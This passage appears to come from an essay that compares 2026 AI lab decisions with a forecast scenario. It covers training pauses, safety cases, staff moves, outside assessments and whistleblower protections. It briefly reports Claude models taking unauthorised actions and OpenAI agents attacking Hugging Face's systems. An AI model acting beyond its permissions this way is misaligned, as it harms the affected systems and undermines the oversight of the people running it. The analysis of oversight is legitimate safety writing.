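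Coxon's resignation received far more public attention than most resignations. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attribute a surge of interest in AI risk to the resignation and to the chief executives' later calls for a slowdown. Amodei published his own call within days. He had already signed the July letter, so the resignation may have affected the timing of his call more than his views.

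Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic said the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew rapidly to more than 5,000 staff (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Anthropic said it remained true to its vision of putting safety first.

### Work the labs delayed

Several decisions in the second half of 2026 show labs giving up time for safety reasons.

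| Decision | Reason given | Who attests to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some work, August | A model might pose critical cybersecurity risks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic pauses some training and testing, reported on 1 September | Claude models took unauthorised actions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models, 25 September | Incidents involving its AI agents over the summer | OpenAI |
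| Anthropic holds back the general release of new models, autumn | Its filters against misuse were not good enough | Amodei |
| Anthropic limits its staff's use of a new model, autumn | The model needed more testing and monitoring | Amodei |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, November | Security of the weights, and alignment | Amodei and a company spokesperson |

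The first three pauses followed incidents or test results that would have been hard to ignore. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI thought its next model might be a much better hacker (International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026)). Anthropic paused six months after dropping its promise to pause. Its pause affected some of its reinforcement learning (Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026)). The company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed (Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

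Safety staff may have asked for these pauses, but executives could have paused anyway to avoid lawsuits, new regulation or another embarrassing attack. Nolan suggests that growing concern among employees, including that expressed in the July letter, was part of the reason. The companies mention the incidents in their explanations.

The pauses were also limited. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Four weeks later it paused training of its latest models, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026), which quotes the Associated Press. The pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer.

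On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a more permanent check, under which companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would become a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that full safety cases are still an aspiration and that the company is working on a framework to codify the practice.

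If OpenAI adopts such a rule, its safety staff will gain leverage similar to what Anthropic's staff had under the old policy, because training could not continue without the document. That leverage would depend largely on who can reject a weak document. OpenAI told Mills in November that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but did not say in the quoted reply whether they included this rule or had delayed a particular model. A week earlier, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had described safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from sealed test environments during research to close monitoring once staff use the model.

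Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the best evidence against the scenario's account. Amodei said the decision was proactive and did not follow an incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security staff are mostly blocked from measures that could slow research. The top American labs were within about two months of one another in 2025, so if that is still true, a six-week delay could erase most of any lead Anthropic has. OpenBrain's committee keeps using Agent-4 to protect a lead of about the same size.

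But delaying a model that does not exist yet is easier than giving up one the company already relies on. Anthropic's limit on internal use is closer to what OpenBrain's safety researchers request. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. He did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted in that passage. Staff could still use the model to some extent, whereas OpenBrain's researchers want the company to go back to the previous one.

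Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, though he has an interest in saying so. He made the claim 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Outside critics may therefore have influenced the delay as much as Anthropic's own staff did. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

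Along with the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, into safety work in November. In the months before, it had transferred dozens of other technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run its models. The moves add capacity for safety work, and the senior leaders may bring authority to it. They do not necessarily slow the company down, because better safeguards can let it release a model sooner. Anthropic had also moved staff to safeguards shortly before it released Claude Fable 5 in June.

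Safety-minded employees can also influence labs by choosing where to work. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the same practices. This influence depends on labs needing the recruits, so employees will lose it if AI replaces most researchers at real labs, as it does at OpenBrain.

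Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can in theory override company decisions on safety, including by delaying or stopping a release, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, pointed out that the trust has no authority over day-to-day decisions, and a former employee doubted that it had any meaningful power. Amodei presents the autumn's delays as the company's own choices.

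### Whistleblowers and leaks

In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety in May 2027 because it fears leaks. Something similar may have happened before the scenario was written, when OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that a memo he had sent the board about weak security had counted against him. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

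Two months later, former OpenAI employees and others signed an open letter accusing AI companies of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns (The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). Kokotajlo signed it, so the scenario's account of sidelined staff may partly reflect his own experience. By then OpenAI had dropped exit agreements under which former employees could lose their shares for criticising the company. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

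California's frontier AI law has protected some employees since January 2026. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The law covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Someone like Coxon, who worked on training methods, might not qualify. The law also doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may tell, so OpenBrain's whistleblower, who gives a memo to a newspaper, could not rely on it.

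In November, more than two dozen people spoke to Mills about unreleased models, most of them anonymously. This is the closest real event to the leak that the scenario places in October 2027, but Axios did not publish an internal memo asking a lab to stop using a particular model. None of the predictions about dismissals, a leaked warning and an overruled request are due yet.

In November OpenAI began a first phase of assessments in which outside evaluators from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the lab. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for discussions with employees, resolving disputes and publishing the results. The assessments may give employees an alternative to leaking, since a worried researcher could take a problem to an assessor instead of a reporter. How much the public then learns would depend on the rules for publication.
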